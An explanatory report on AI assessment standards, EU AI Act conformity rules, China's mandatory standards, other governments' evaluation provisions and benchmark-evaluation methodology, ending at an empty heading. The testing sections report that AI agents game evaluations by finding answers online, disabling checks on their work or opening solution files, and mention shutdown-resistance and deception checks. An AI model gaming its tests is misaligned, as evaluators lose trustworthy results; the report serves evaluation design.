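# International standards for assessing AI systems and self-regulation by AI firms

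## What standards, conformity assessment and self-regulation are

A standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, methods or guidance for repeated use. For example, standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the way laboratories measure the current that leaks from a kettle. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and the main international committee for them dates from 2017. Conformity assessment means showing, by a self-check or an outside check, that a product, system or organisation meets set requirements. Where no outside requirement applies, AI firms rely on self-regulation, which means they write, apply and enforce their own rules, alone or through an industry body.

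The subject raises three questions. Is any international standard for assessing AI binding, so that a firm that ignores it faces legal consequences? If not, could governments and standards bodies create one? And do trust and predictability lead people and companies to adopt AI, as advocates of standards usually assume? The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards "enhance trust among consumers and businesses" and that separate national requirements hold back adoption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards also credits them with fostering trust and market acceptance. Both organisations have a stake in the last question, because the ICC's members pay for every extra set of national rules and the Commission wants firms to use the standards it has ordered.

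### Standards and laws

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, separates technical regulations, which governments impose, from standards, which are voluntary, as the US International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains. ISO/IEC Guide 2, the standards bodies' own vocabulary, has a broader definition that covers both mandatory and voluntary standards, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) handbook *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022).

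A standard may become a technical regulation if a law mandates it, according to *Technical barriers to trade*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). The same text can therefore be optional in one country and compulsory in another. A hospital or ministry can create a similar obligation on a smaller scale by writing a standard into its purchase contracts.

The European Union uses an approach between the two. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, called a harmonised standard, to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because an authority that objects must show that the product does not meet those requirements.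 A firm can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but this usually involves more work and risk.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Role of Standards* (2024) notes that requirements use "shall", while guidelines use "should" or "may". ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, is a guideline. For instance, it says that top management "should consider" how it communicates its policies on AI risk. It is hard to see how a firm could fail such a clause, so a customer learns little from a firm's claim to comply with it.

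### Who writes and tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two largest general-purpose standards bodies, and their members are national organisations such as ANSI. Their joint committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), and ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat. Many outside organisations have access to the committee's documents, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. In July 2026 Luxembourg's standards agency counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 more in development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

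CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. In June 2021 they set up their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, which drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Portail Qualité counted 18 standards published by JTC 21 and 35 in development. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment but do not draft the standards.

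In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, does measurement research and standards work. Its AI testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the literature still uses the name it had until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its remit also includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign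 governments, which makes it harder to regard it as a neutral assessor. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can examine the underlying capabilities.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. The American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other governments have similar institutes, and since November 2024 these have belonged, along with the American centre, to an international network that compares testing methods. The network can recommend a method but cannot require developers to use it.

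There are few major AI developers. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company (long known as xAI). Mistral is the best-known European developer, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are prominent in China. Much of the debate about assessment concerns these companies' frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

### What exactly a standard covers

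A claim that some AI "meets the standard" can mean several quite different things, and people often run them together.

The difference between a model and a system can cause confusion. A model is the trained core that turns an input into an output. A system is what a person or company uses, which includes the model and its instructions, filters, connected tools and interface. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in software that ranks job applicants. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), EU law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A test of the model alone is weak evidence of whether the ranking software treats applicants fairly, because fairness also depends on what the software's builder put around the model and on who applies.

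A product standard sets requirements for the thing on sale, while a management-system standard covers how the organisation that makes it runs its processes, including who is responsible, what staff record and how they handle complaints. The European standard EN 18286 is a management-system standard. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it covers the quality management system of organisations that provide AI systems, chiefly those the AI Act classes as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that firms most often cite, is also a management-system standard. Good processes probably make bad products less likely, but an auditor can find every procedure in order at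 a company whose system makes poor decisions.

Finally, a test method measures performance without setting the level that is acceptable. NIST has tested commercial facial recognition software since 2002 and published the results, including differences in accuracy by race and gender. Measurements alone cannot determine whether a police force may use software with a given error rate or a given gap between groups. NTIA found that standards bodies hesitate to settle such disputes over values and may not be equipped to. They tend to publish ways of measuring risk without a threshold for unacceptable risk. This keeps a standard usable as technology changes, but it also means that the public cannot take compliance as evidence of acceptable risk. NTIA concluded that law or regulation has to supply the threshold.

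### From requirement to legal consequence

Electric kettles sold in the EU are an example of law, standards and testing working well together. The law requires that a kettle not endanger its user. That is too vague to test, so a standard breaks it down into specific requirements, such as how much current may leak to the parts a user can touch. The standard also gives a test method, which specifies the voltage, how long the kettle runs and where the technician attaches the meter. The test measures the leakage current in milliamperes, and the result is compared with a limit set in the standard.

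Next, somebody has to vouch for the outcome. The kettle's maker may do this itself, in a declaration of conformity. Many makers also pay for certification, a written statement by an outside body that the product meets the requirements. Because a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer is competent, a recognised body may also confirm that the certifier or laboratory can do its job, which is called accreditation. The International Trade Administration counts all of these, from laboratory testing to the supplier's own declaration, as conformity assessment. The kettle may then legally go on sale across the EU, though the authorities can order it off the shelves if it turns out to be dangerous.

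For AI, the first link is incomplete. Legal requirements exist in some places, above all in the EU, but they use words such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, which need to be broken down in the same way as "not endanger its user". The Commission asked for European standards in ten areas. In Portail Qualité's list of July 2026, only one of these, the quality management standard, had been published as a full European standard. Those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and datasets were still drafts.

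Test methods are weaker still. SC 42 has published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but its series on testing AI and its standard on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems remain in development. Testing AI can also be harder than testing a kettle for leakage, because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, can sometimes find ways to score well on a test without having the quality it is meant to measure. The research blog of NIST's centre includes a piece entitled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

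The pass mark is mostly missing, for the reasons NTIA gave. Certification has advanced furthest for organisations, which are the easiest to certify. Since 2025, an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has covered the bodies that certify AI management systems. For AI systems themselves, the international guidance on designing a certification scheme and the European conformity assessment framework were both still in draft in July 2026. Suitable assessors may also be scarce. One research group told NTIA before its 2024 report that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models, though the field has grown since.

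The last step in the process varies by country. ABC News contrasts AI with cars in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. American testing of AI models depends on voluntary agreements.

The weakest parts of this chain are the test method and the pass mark. A parliament can add a fine by passing a law, but if nobody has agreed on the test, the firm and the regulator will argue over what compliance means. The firm also loses the kettle maker's main benefit, which is knowing in advance whether the product is legal.

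### From self-regulation to law

Rules for AI firms range from those a company can rewrite at any time to those only a legislature can change. Pure self-regulation is the loosest form. Its typical document is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes which model capabilities or risks will trigger which safeguards. The developer writes the framework, judges whether it has reached a trigger, and may amend the text.

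An industry code is a set of common rules that several firms agree on, usually through a trade body. It gives competitors some ability to complain when a firm breaks the rules, and that firm faces embarrassment or, at worst, expulsion.

Government-backed codes vary widely, and a government's backing does not necessarily make a code binding. In 2023 the G7 countries adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code is voluntary, and so is reporting on compliance through a framework run by the OECD, as the ICC describes. On 29 September 2026, the heads of leading American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Firms that train or deploy frontier models are to set up internal controls and monitoring, staff a team to run them and fix problems, bring in independent outside reviewers, and have an independent committee of the board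 oversee the repairs, according to *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports, but it is not legally binding. The text provides no penalty for a firm that breaks its promises, and by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

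The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary and backed by government, but it is much more closely tied to law. It offers developers a way to meet obligations that the AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign the code. Following the code gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard, because the European Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

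Law is at the binding end of the range, and it may set out its own technical requirements or refer to a standard for them. The ICC favours referring to standards, but concedes that while they can explain how to meet a regulation, they "cannot extend regulation". If no law requires developers to test a model before release, they are still free to skip the test, even if a standard describes an excellent one.

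## Which rules for assessing AI already bind, and where

Four questions are usually enough to show how far a document on assessing AI binds anyone.

1. Who issued it? A parliament can impose duties on firms, but a standards body cannot.
2. In which states does it have legal force? A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and a standard binds only where a law or contract makes it compulsory.
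3. Does it set a measurable requirement? "Appropriate accuracy" is not measurable until somebody specifies a test and a score.
4. What follows from failure? The answer may be a fine, a ban on sales, a lost contract or nothing at all.

Many documents do well on two or three of these questions and badly on the rest, so a headline about a "binding" or "global" rule can be true but misleading. The table shows the position in December 2026.

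| Instrument | Issuer | Where it has legal force | Measurable requirement | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Nowhere by itself | For a firm's processes only | Loss of a certificate, perhaps of a contract |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | EU | EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly left to standards | Fines and removal from the market, once the duties apply |
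| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Optional, but with legal effect across the EU | For a firm's processes only | No presumption of conformity |
| AI Act, most capable models | EU | EU, already | A duty to test, with no pass mark | Fines |
| GB 45438-2025 | China's standards authorities | China | Yes, for labels on AI-generated content | Penalties under Chinese law |
| Plan for evaluating frontier models | Australia | Nowhere yet | Still open | None yet |
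| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | States that ratify it, once it is in force | No | No fine for firms in the treaty itself |

### The EU's high-risk rules

*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) lists hiring among the high-risk uses of AI, along with critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The AI Act calls a company that sells software for ranking job applicants a provider and gives it two sets of duties.

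One set of rules, Articles 8 to 15, covers the software and requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other set covers the company and includes Article 17, which requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building and testing the software and for dealing with problems after the sale. None of these articles specifies an error rate.

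Under Article 40, an AI system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers once the Official Journal has cited that standard, not when CEN and CENELEC publish it. Before citation, the European Commission reviews whether the text accurately reflects the Act. A cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a provider can look up which requirements its system is presumed to meet.

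The company must then carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43. For hiring software this is an internal check, so the company assesses its own product and signs the declaration. No outsider has to test the software before then, though an authority may test it later. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's duties. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

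AI inside a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, is assessed under that law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows this for high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. The harmonised standards available so far do not come close to covering them, so the missing standards affect who does the assessment as well as how it is done.

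### EN 18286 and the delayed dates

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, covers Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

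According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard requires a quality management system to cover regulatory compliance, design and development, data management, risk management, testing and validation, technical documentation, monitoring after sale, and the handling of changes. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the October 2025 draft as turning Article 17 into controls that a firm can put in place and an auditor can check. An auditor could ask the hiring company who approves a new version of the software, which tests staff run before release, and where they keep the results.

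EN 18286 covers the provider's processes, so it sets no score that the software must reach. A company could follow the standard, find that its software makes more mistakes with older applicants, record this properly and still have no numerical limit in the standard against which to judge the gap. Other provisions of the Act might well prevent the company from selling the software, but following EN 18286 gives it no presumption that it complies with them.

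The standard covers only one article of the Act, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that it "changes everything" seems too strong. But it does give firms a presumption of conformity, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. The European Commission asked for a new standard because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's requirements for a quality management system. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably still reuse much of its paperwork.

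The duties that EN 18286 supports do not apply yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's research service gives the new dates:

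- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products under the safety laws in Annex I.

Thus a provider can now earn a presumption that it meets a duty before the duty applies. This is still useful to a firm with a long development cycle, and customers may ask for compliance early. But nobody can yet fine the hiring company under the AI Act for having no quality management system.

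The European Union also softened the duty for smaller firms. A provider's effort on its quality management system is to be proportionate to its size, and all small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified version, which the original Act reserved for the very smallest firms. Smaller providers may therefore keep shorter records, but they must still reach the level of protection that their systems need.

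### The EU's rules for the most capable models

General-purpose models have separate rules, which already apply. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026.

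No harmonised standard explains how to do the testing. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points developers to the EU's code of practice instead. So although the EU can punish a developer that does not evaluate its model, it has no agreed score that counts as failing.

### China's mandatory standards

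China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, whose numbers begin with GB, and recommended ones, whose numbers begin with GB/T. A Chinese standard can therefore bind firms directly, whereas firms can always comply with EU law without following a European harmonised standard.

GB 45438-2025, China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, has been in force since 1 September 2025. Its requirements are easy to measure. For instance, the height of the lettering in a label on an AI-generated picture must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. But the standard covers only labelling, so a firm can comply fully even if its model gives dangerous advice.

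China's security requirements for public generative AI services are much closer to an evaluation. In 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document with numerical pass marks. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 from it, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A later national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended rather than mandatory.

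In practice, the recommendation has more force than its name suggests, because providers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. A provider that ignores the recommended tests clearly puts its registration at risk.

This is probably the closest thing to an official pass mark for language models. Answers that violate "core socialist values" count as unacceptable, so a high score partly measures political conformity. Other governments could borrow the design, with its question bank, random sample and fixed threshold, but would need different questions.

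### Twenty middle powers

Most governments have neither a market as large as the EU's nor a frontier developer at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments have written down about governing general-purpose AI. The sample includes the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil, South Korea, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and counts the EU as a jurisdiction alongside France and Germany. It excludes the United States and China because the paper defines a middle power as a jurisdiction of some weight that hosts no frontier developer.

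Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They coded individual provisions instead of whole laws because a long AI law may contain only one sentence about testing. A provision counted under evaluation and verification only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check an identified thing. The researchers recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

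They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Ninety involve self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some provisions let a firm choose either kind of assessment. Outside assessors tend to get involved at certification, when the developer has made most of its decisions.

Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act, apply to the entity that built the model. The Korean provision appears to be a borderline case, since the paper's abstract reports no binding evaluation duty on model developers outside the EU. The other four include a Brazilian rule that courts must have the impact assessments of their AI audited, which hardly affects the companies building frontier models.

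The researchers generally counted each section of a document as one record, so a long guideline can add more to the counts than a short, strict law. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions for their spread and the languages the team could read, and the results may not hold for other countries. Still, with only six of the 136 provisions binding, a different way of counting would be unlikely to show a widespread legal duty.

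The great majority of provisions also name a type of test without specifying a benchmark or threshold. Safety testing is the most common type, appearing in 21 provisions. Human uplift testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon. It appears twice, in the EU's code of practice and in the British AI Security Institute's description of its own methods. Tests of whether people can stop or override a system appear four times, three of them in one framework from the Australian state of New South Wales.

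Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The British institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it finds something alarming, it can publish the result or talk to the company, but it cannot order a change.

Bills before legislatures in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would impose stricter duties, but they do not yet bind firms. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and the two Chilean experts the researchers consulted expected it to go no further in its present form. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

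### Pressure without a law

Some of the pressure on firms comes from outside binding law. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires testing before release and again after a major update. Companies that sell to the government will lose that business if they refuse, though other companies can ignore the guideline. One Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that the recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey".

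Financial supervisors have similar influence. In 2026 the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance that calls for qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of outside AI suppliers every year. The guidance is aimed at licensed banks and other financial institutions, which presumably pass the demand on to their suppliers. This can work well because the supervisor already knows the institutions and controls their licences. But coverage is patchy, since a model that is thoroughly reviewed for a bank may be sold to a school without any review.

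### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 Australia proposed a plan for independent evaluation of frontier models. As a proposal, it does not yet require developers to hand over or change their models.

The plan would be a change for Australia, where almost all existing evaluation provisions concern the government's own use of AI. Of the 25 provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted, 13 come from New South Wales. Agencies in that state must use its assessment framework, which includes unusually pointed questions, such as whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception. But the framework applies to the agency using the system, which may have little access to the underlying model. The national safety institute has no enforcement powers.

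The effect of any eventual Australian law therefore depends largely on whether it gives independent evaluators access to the model, ideally before release, and gives someone the power to act on a bad result. Without these provisions, Australia would have an institute like Britain's, which is worth having but relies on developers' goodwill. Australia also hosts no frontier developer, so its strongest threat would be to restrict a model's sale or use in a fairly small market.

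### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member states. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to Schwab and colleagues. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and ten parties signed on the first day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

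The convention binds only those that have ratified it, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to where it has legal effect. It cannot enter into force until five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

The convention's duties also fall on states. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This requirement covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks by other appropriate means. A state could therefore comply without requiring private developers to run any particular test, and the convention contains no special duties for frontier models.

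The Council of Europe has also published an assessment method, HUDERIA, which its AI committee adopted in November 2024. An assessor first asks what the system is for and whom it could affect, then consults the people concerned. The assessor then estimates how serious and how likely each possible harm is, how many people it would reach and whether it could be undone, and finally plans how to reduce the harms.

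Assessors using this method might find a problem with the hiring software that no accuracy test would catch, such as rejected applicants having no way to challenge a decision. But two competent assessors could rate the same system differently, and the method sets no threshold for failure. States are also free to use another method.

The convention's reach is also uneven. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income members of the OECD. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state took part. Countries that did not help draft a treaty can still join it, but they may feel less attached to its terms.

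### Is there a binding international standard?

No international standard for AI in general requires developers in several countries to evaluate their models or systems by an agreed method and meet an agreed result.

The EU's AI Act is the best argument for a different answer. It applies in 27 countries and, unlike any ISO standard, binds American and Chinese companies that sell AI systems there. However, it is the law of one bloc, and the only harmonised standard under it concerns management. European standards on accuracy and robustness are in preparation and could join it before December 2027 if the Official Journal cites them. They would still be optional, and it is uncertain whether they will contain pass marks.

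International rules for assessing AI can be binding within a single sector. For example, UN vehicle regulations already set tests for automated lane-keeping, which manufacturers must pass to get approval under those rules in the countries that apply them. The narrowness of the task helps, because regulators can describe the road, the speed and the car that cuts in ahead, and then agree on what the vehicle must do.

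## Turning a property of an AI system into a repeatable test

A test for automated lane-keeping can work across borders because laboratories in different countries can run it on the same car and get about the same result. A binding test for AI would also need to give consistent results across laboratories. Otherwise a firm that failed at one laboratory could try another, and a court would have to decide which result was right before it could decide whether the firm had broken the law.

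The network of national AI institutes has tried to write down a common procedure. The American centre founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the later name reflects a narrower focus on measurement. They met in San Diego in December 2025, published a list of agreed points in February 2026, and had their first guidance ready for a meeting in Seoul in July, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. (UK AISI is the British AI Security Institute.)

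That guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft the American centre published in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts as setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The guidance and the draft are both voluntary and concern automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks (the benchmark) and software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

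### Deciding what to measure

The evaluator starts with the objective, which is usually a decision that the result will inform. Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to choose between two models. The network points out that a hiring application can aim for recall, missing few strong candidates, or for precision, letting few unqualified ones through. High recall leaves the employer with more CVs to read, while high precision excludes some good applicants. The evaluator needs to know which the company prefers before calling either model better. If nobody has settled the objective, this usually becomes obvious at the end, when the results would not change anyone's decision.

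The next step is to define the construct, meaning the specific ability to measure. "Understanding CVs" is too vague, because two testers would interpret it differently. "Stating correctly whether an applicant meets a given job requirement" is easier to test consistently, but it leaves out much of what a recruiter does. The network advises evaluators to write down what their definition excludes and to measure each skill separately. For instance, a model might read dates perfectly but misjudge foreign degrees, and a single average score would hide this.

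A test has construct validity if it measures that ability. One warning sign is a score that changes with something irrelevant. If the model does much worse on CVs laid out in two columns, the test is partly measuring how well the model handles page layouts. The network asks evaluators to explain why their tasks represent the ability, compare them with existing tests of it, and state the limitations. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must also show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

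Then the evaluator chooses a benchmark. A public one costs little to use, and the evaluator can check results against those others have published. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, and the questions may not match the objective closely. Private questions are less likely to have been in the training data, but outsiders cannot inspect them. The network recommends reading individual questions by hand and checking that the difficulty is suitable, because a benchmark cannot rank models that all score close to 0% or 100%.

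### Getting a score

The protocol is the full set of operating procedures, including how the tester words the prompts and scores the answers. According to the network, every model should be graded the same way, but the conditions under which the models answer can differ. Identical prompts give a clean comparison but may suit one model better than another. Tailoring the prompts gives each model a fairer chance, but the score then also reflects the tester's skill at writing prompts. If slightly rewording the prompts reverses the ranking, the protocol is too fragile to support a claim about which model is better.

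Software can easily grade multiple-choice answers. For free text, testers often use a second model as a judge, which is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of answers. But testers may start to favour whatever a machine can score. The network therefore wants them to justify using automated grading and to compare the judge's grades with human ones on a representative sample. Frequent disagreement shows that the judge is unreliable or that the grading criteria are ambiguous.

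Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities to the level the objective calls for. To learn whether a model could help somebody break into a computer network, the tester should look for its best performance, because a determined attacker will try many prompts. For a company using a model in hiring, performance under realistic conditions matters more.

A tester who does too little elicitation underestimates the model, but too much can lead to overfitting, where the prompts are tuned so closely to the test questions that the score no longer holds for new ones. The network addresses this by splitting the questions into three separate sets. The tester explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompts on 70–80% of the total, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. A final score far below the tuning score is a sign of overfitting.

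Test results also depend on other settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The company hosting the model can also affect results, since two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The network asks evaluators to record the settings, the host, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

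### Running, debugging and reporting

The network recommends starting with small runs to catch errors before paying for the full one. Testers should keep complete logs, including the exact model version and every setting. Logs take effort to organise, but without them nobody can work out why a second laboratory got a different result.

Testers also choose how many attempts the model gets at each question and how to combine the results. If a model solves a task half the time, its average score is 50%. Under pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, it would score about 99.9%. Pass@10 makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it would badly mislead an employer who needs every CV read correctly.

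Testers continue debugging throughout the run. Models sometimes score well by finding the answers online, disabling the checks on their work, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. Turning off internet access prevents some of this, but makes the test less realistic for a product that normally searches the web. The network advises testers to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and to investigate if their results differ substantially from the developer's.

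The guidance has no section on reporting, but evaluators can use the third part of NIST's draft and the network's points of February 2026. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that a report should give enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation, state its uncertainty, and present the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow. They could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. Full disclosure makes results easier to check, but it also spoils the questions for future use and can reveal dangerous material. Canada's institute has since argued for openness by default, with exceptions such as weapons-related questions. Readers can easily spot a report that omits the settings, because they could not repeat the test from it.

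The guidance also excludes several kinds of test:

- agents, although many of the same practices apply to them;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as opposed to what it can do;
- specialist assessments by experts, and human uplift studies.

The guidance also doesn't explain how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results. These are large gaps for anybody hoping to turn it into a binding standard. The EU specifically requires developers of the most capable models to do adversarial testing, which the guidance leaves out. An evaluator who follows every step and gets a score of 83% will find no advice on whether that is good enough. The network intends to work on agents next.

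### How many questions are enough

Suppose the hiring company tests its two models on 500 questions each, and they score 80% and 83%. The second model looks better, but the difference is subject to chance. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to +8 points, so the test has not shown which model is better.

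To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600

questions per model. This assumes that the two sets of answers are independent. If both models answer the same questions, the company can compare them question by question, which usually takes fewer. For example, if they disagree on only 45 of the 500, with the better one right on 30 of those and the other on 15, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the difference becomes statistically significant.

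The network's three-way split makes the problem worse. If the company tunes its prompts on most of a 500-question benchmark, it has only 100 to 150 questions left for the final score, and the standard error of the difference rises to about 5 points. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more. Even so, many benchmarks are probably too small to allow both careful elicitation and fine comparisons.

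The calculation also depends on what the company wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, on the statistical guide AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The first is less uncertain because it doesn't include chance variation from the choice of questions. A difference between two models may therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider population. A standard would normally cover the wider population, since no employer will receive exactly the CVs in the benchmark.

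Showing that failures are rare takes a different calculation. To show with 95% confidence that an AI assistant leaks a password in fewer than 1% of tasks, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a leak. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of completing *n* trials without a leak would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. If one leak occurs, the required total rises to 473 trials. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a leak.

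Such a test can also fail products that meet the limit. An assistant that leaks in 0.5% of tasks is well within the limit, but has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A standard that sets a limit therefore also has to set the number of trials, or firms with equally safe products will have very different chances of passing.

The trials must also be independent, and a tester who repeats one task 299 times learns little about other tasks. Repetition does help to show whether a system is consistent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that ran 14 models five times on each task and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes under identical conditions. If two agents each succeed 70% of the time but only one always fails on the same tasks, a company can keep that agent away from those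 tasks, but it can't do the same for the one that fails unpredictably. The comment urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and its case seems strong for any agent that works without supervision.

### What happened when institutes tested together

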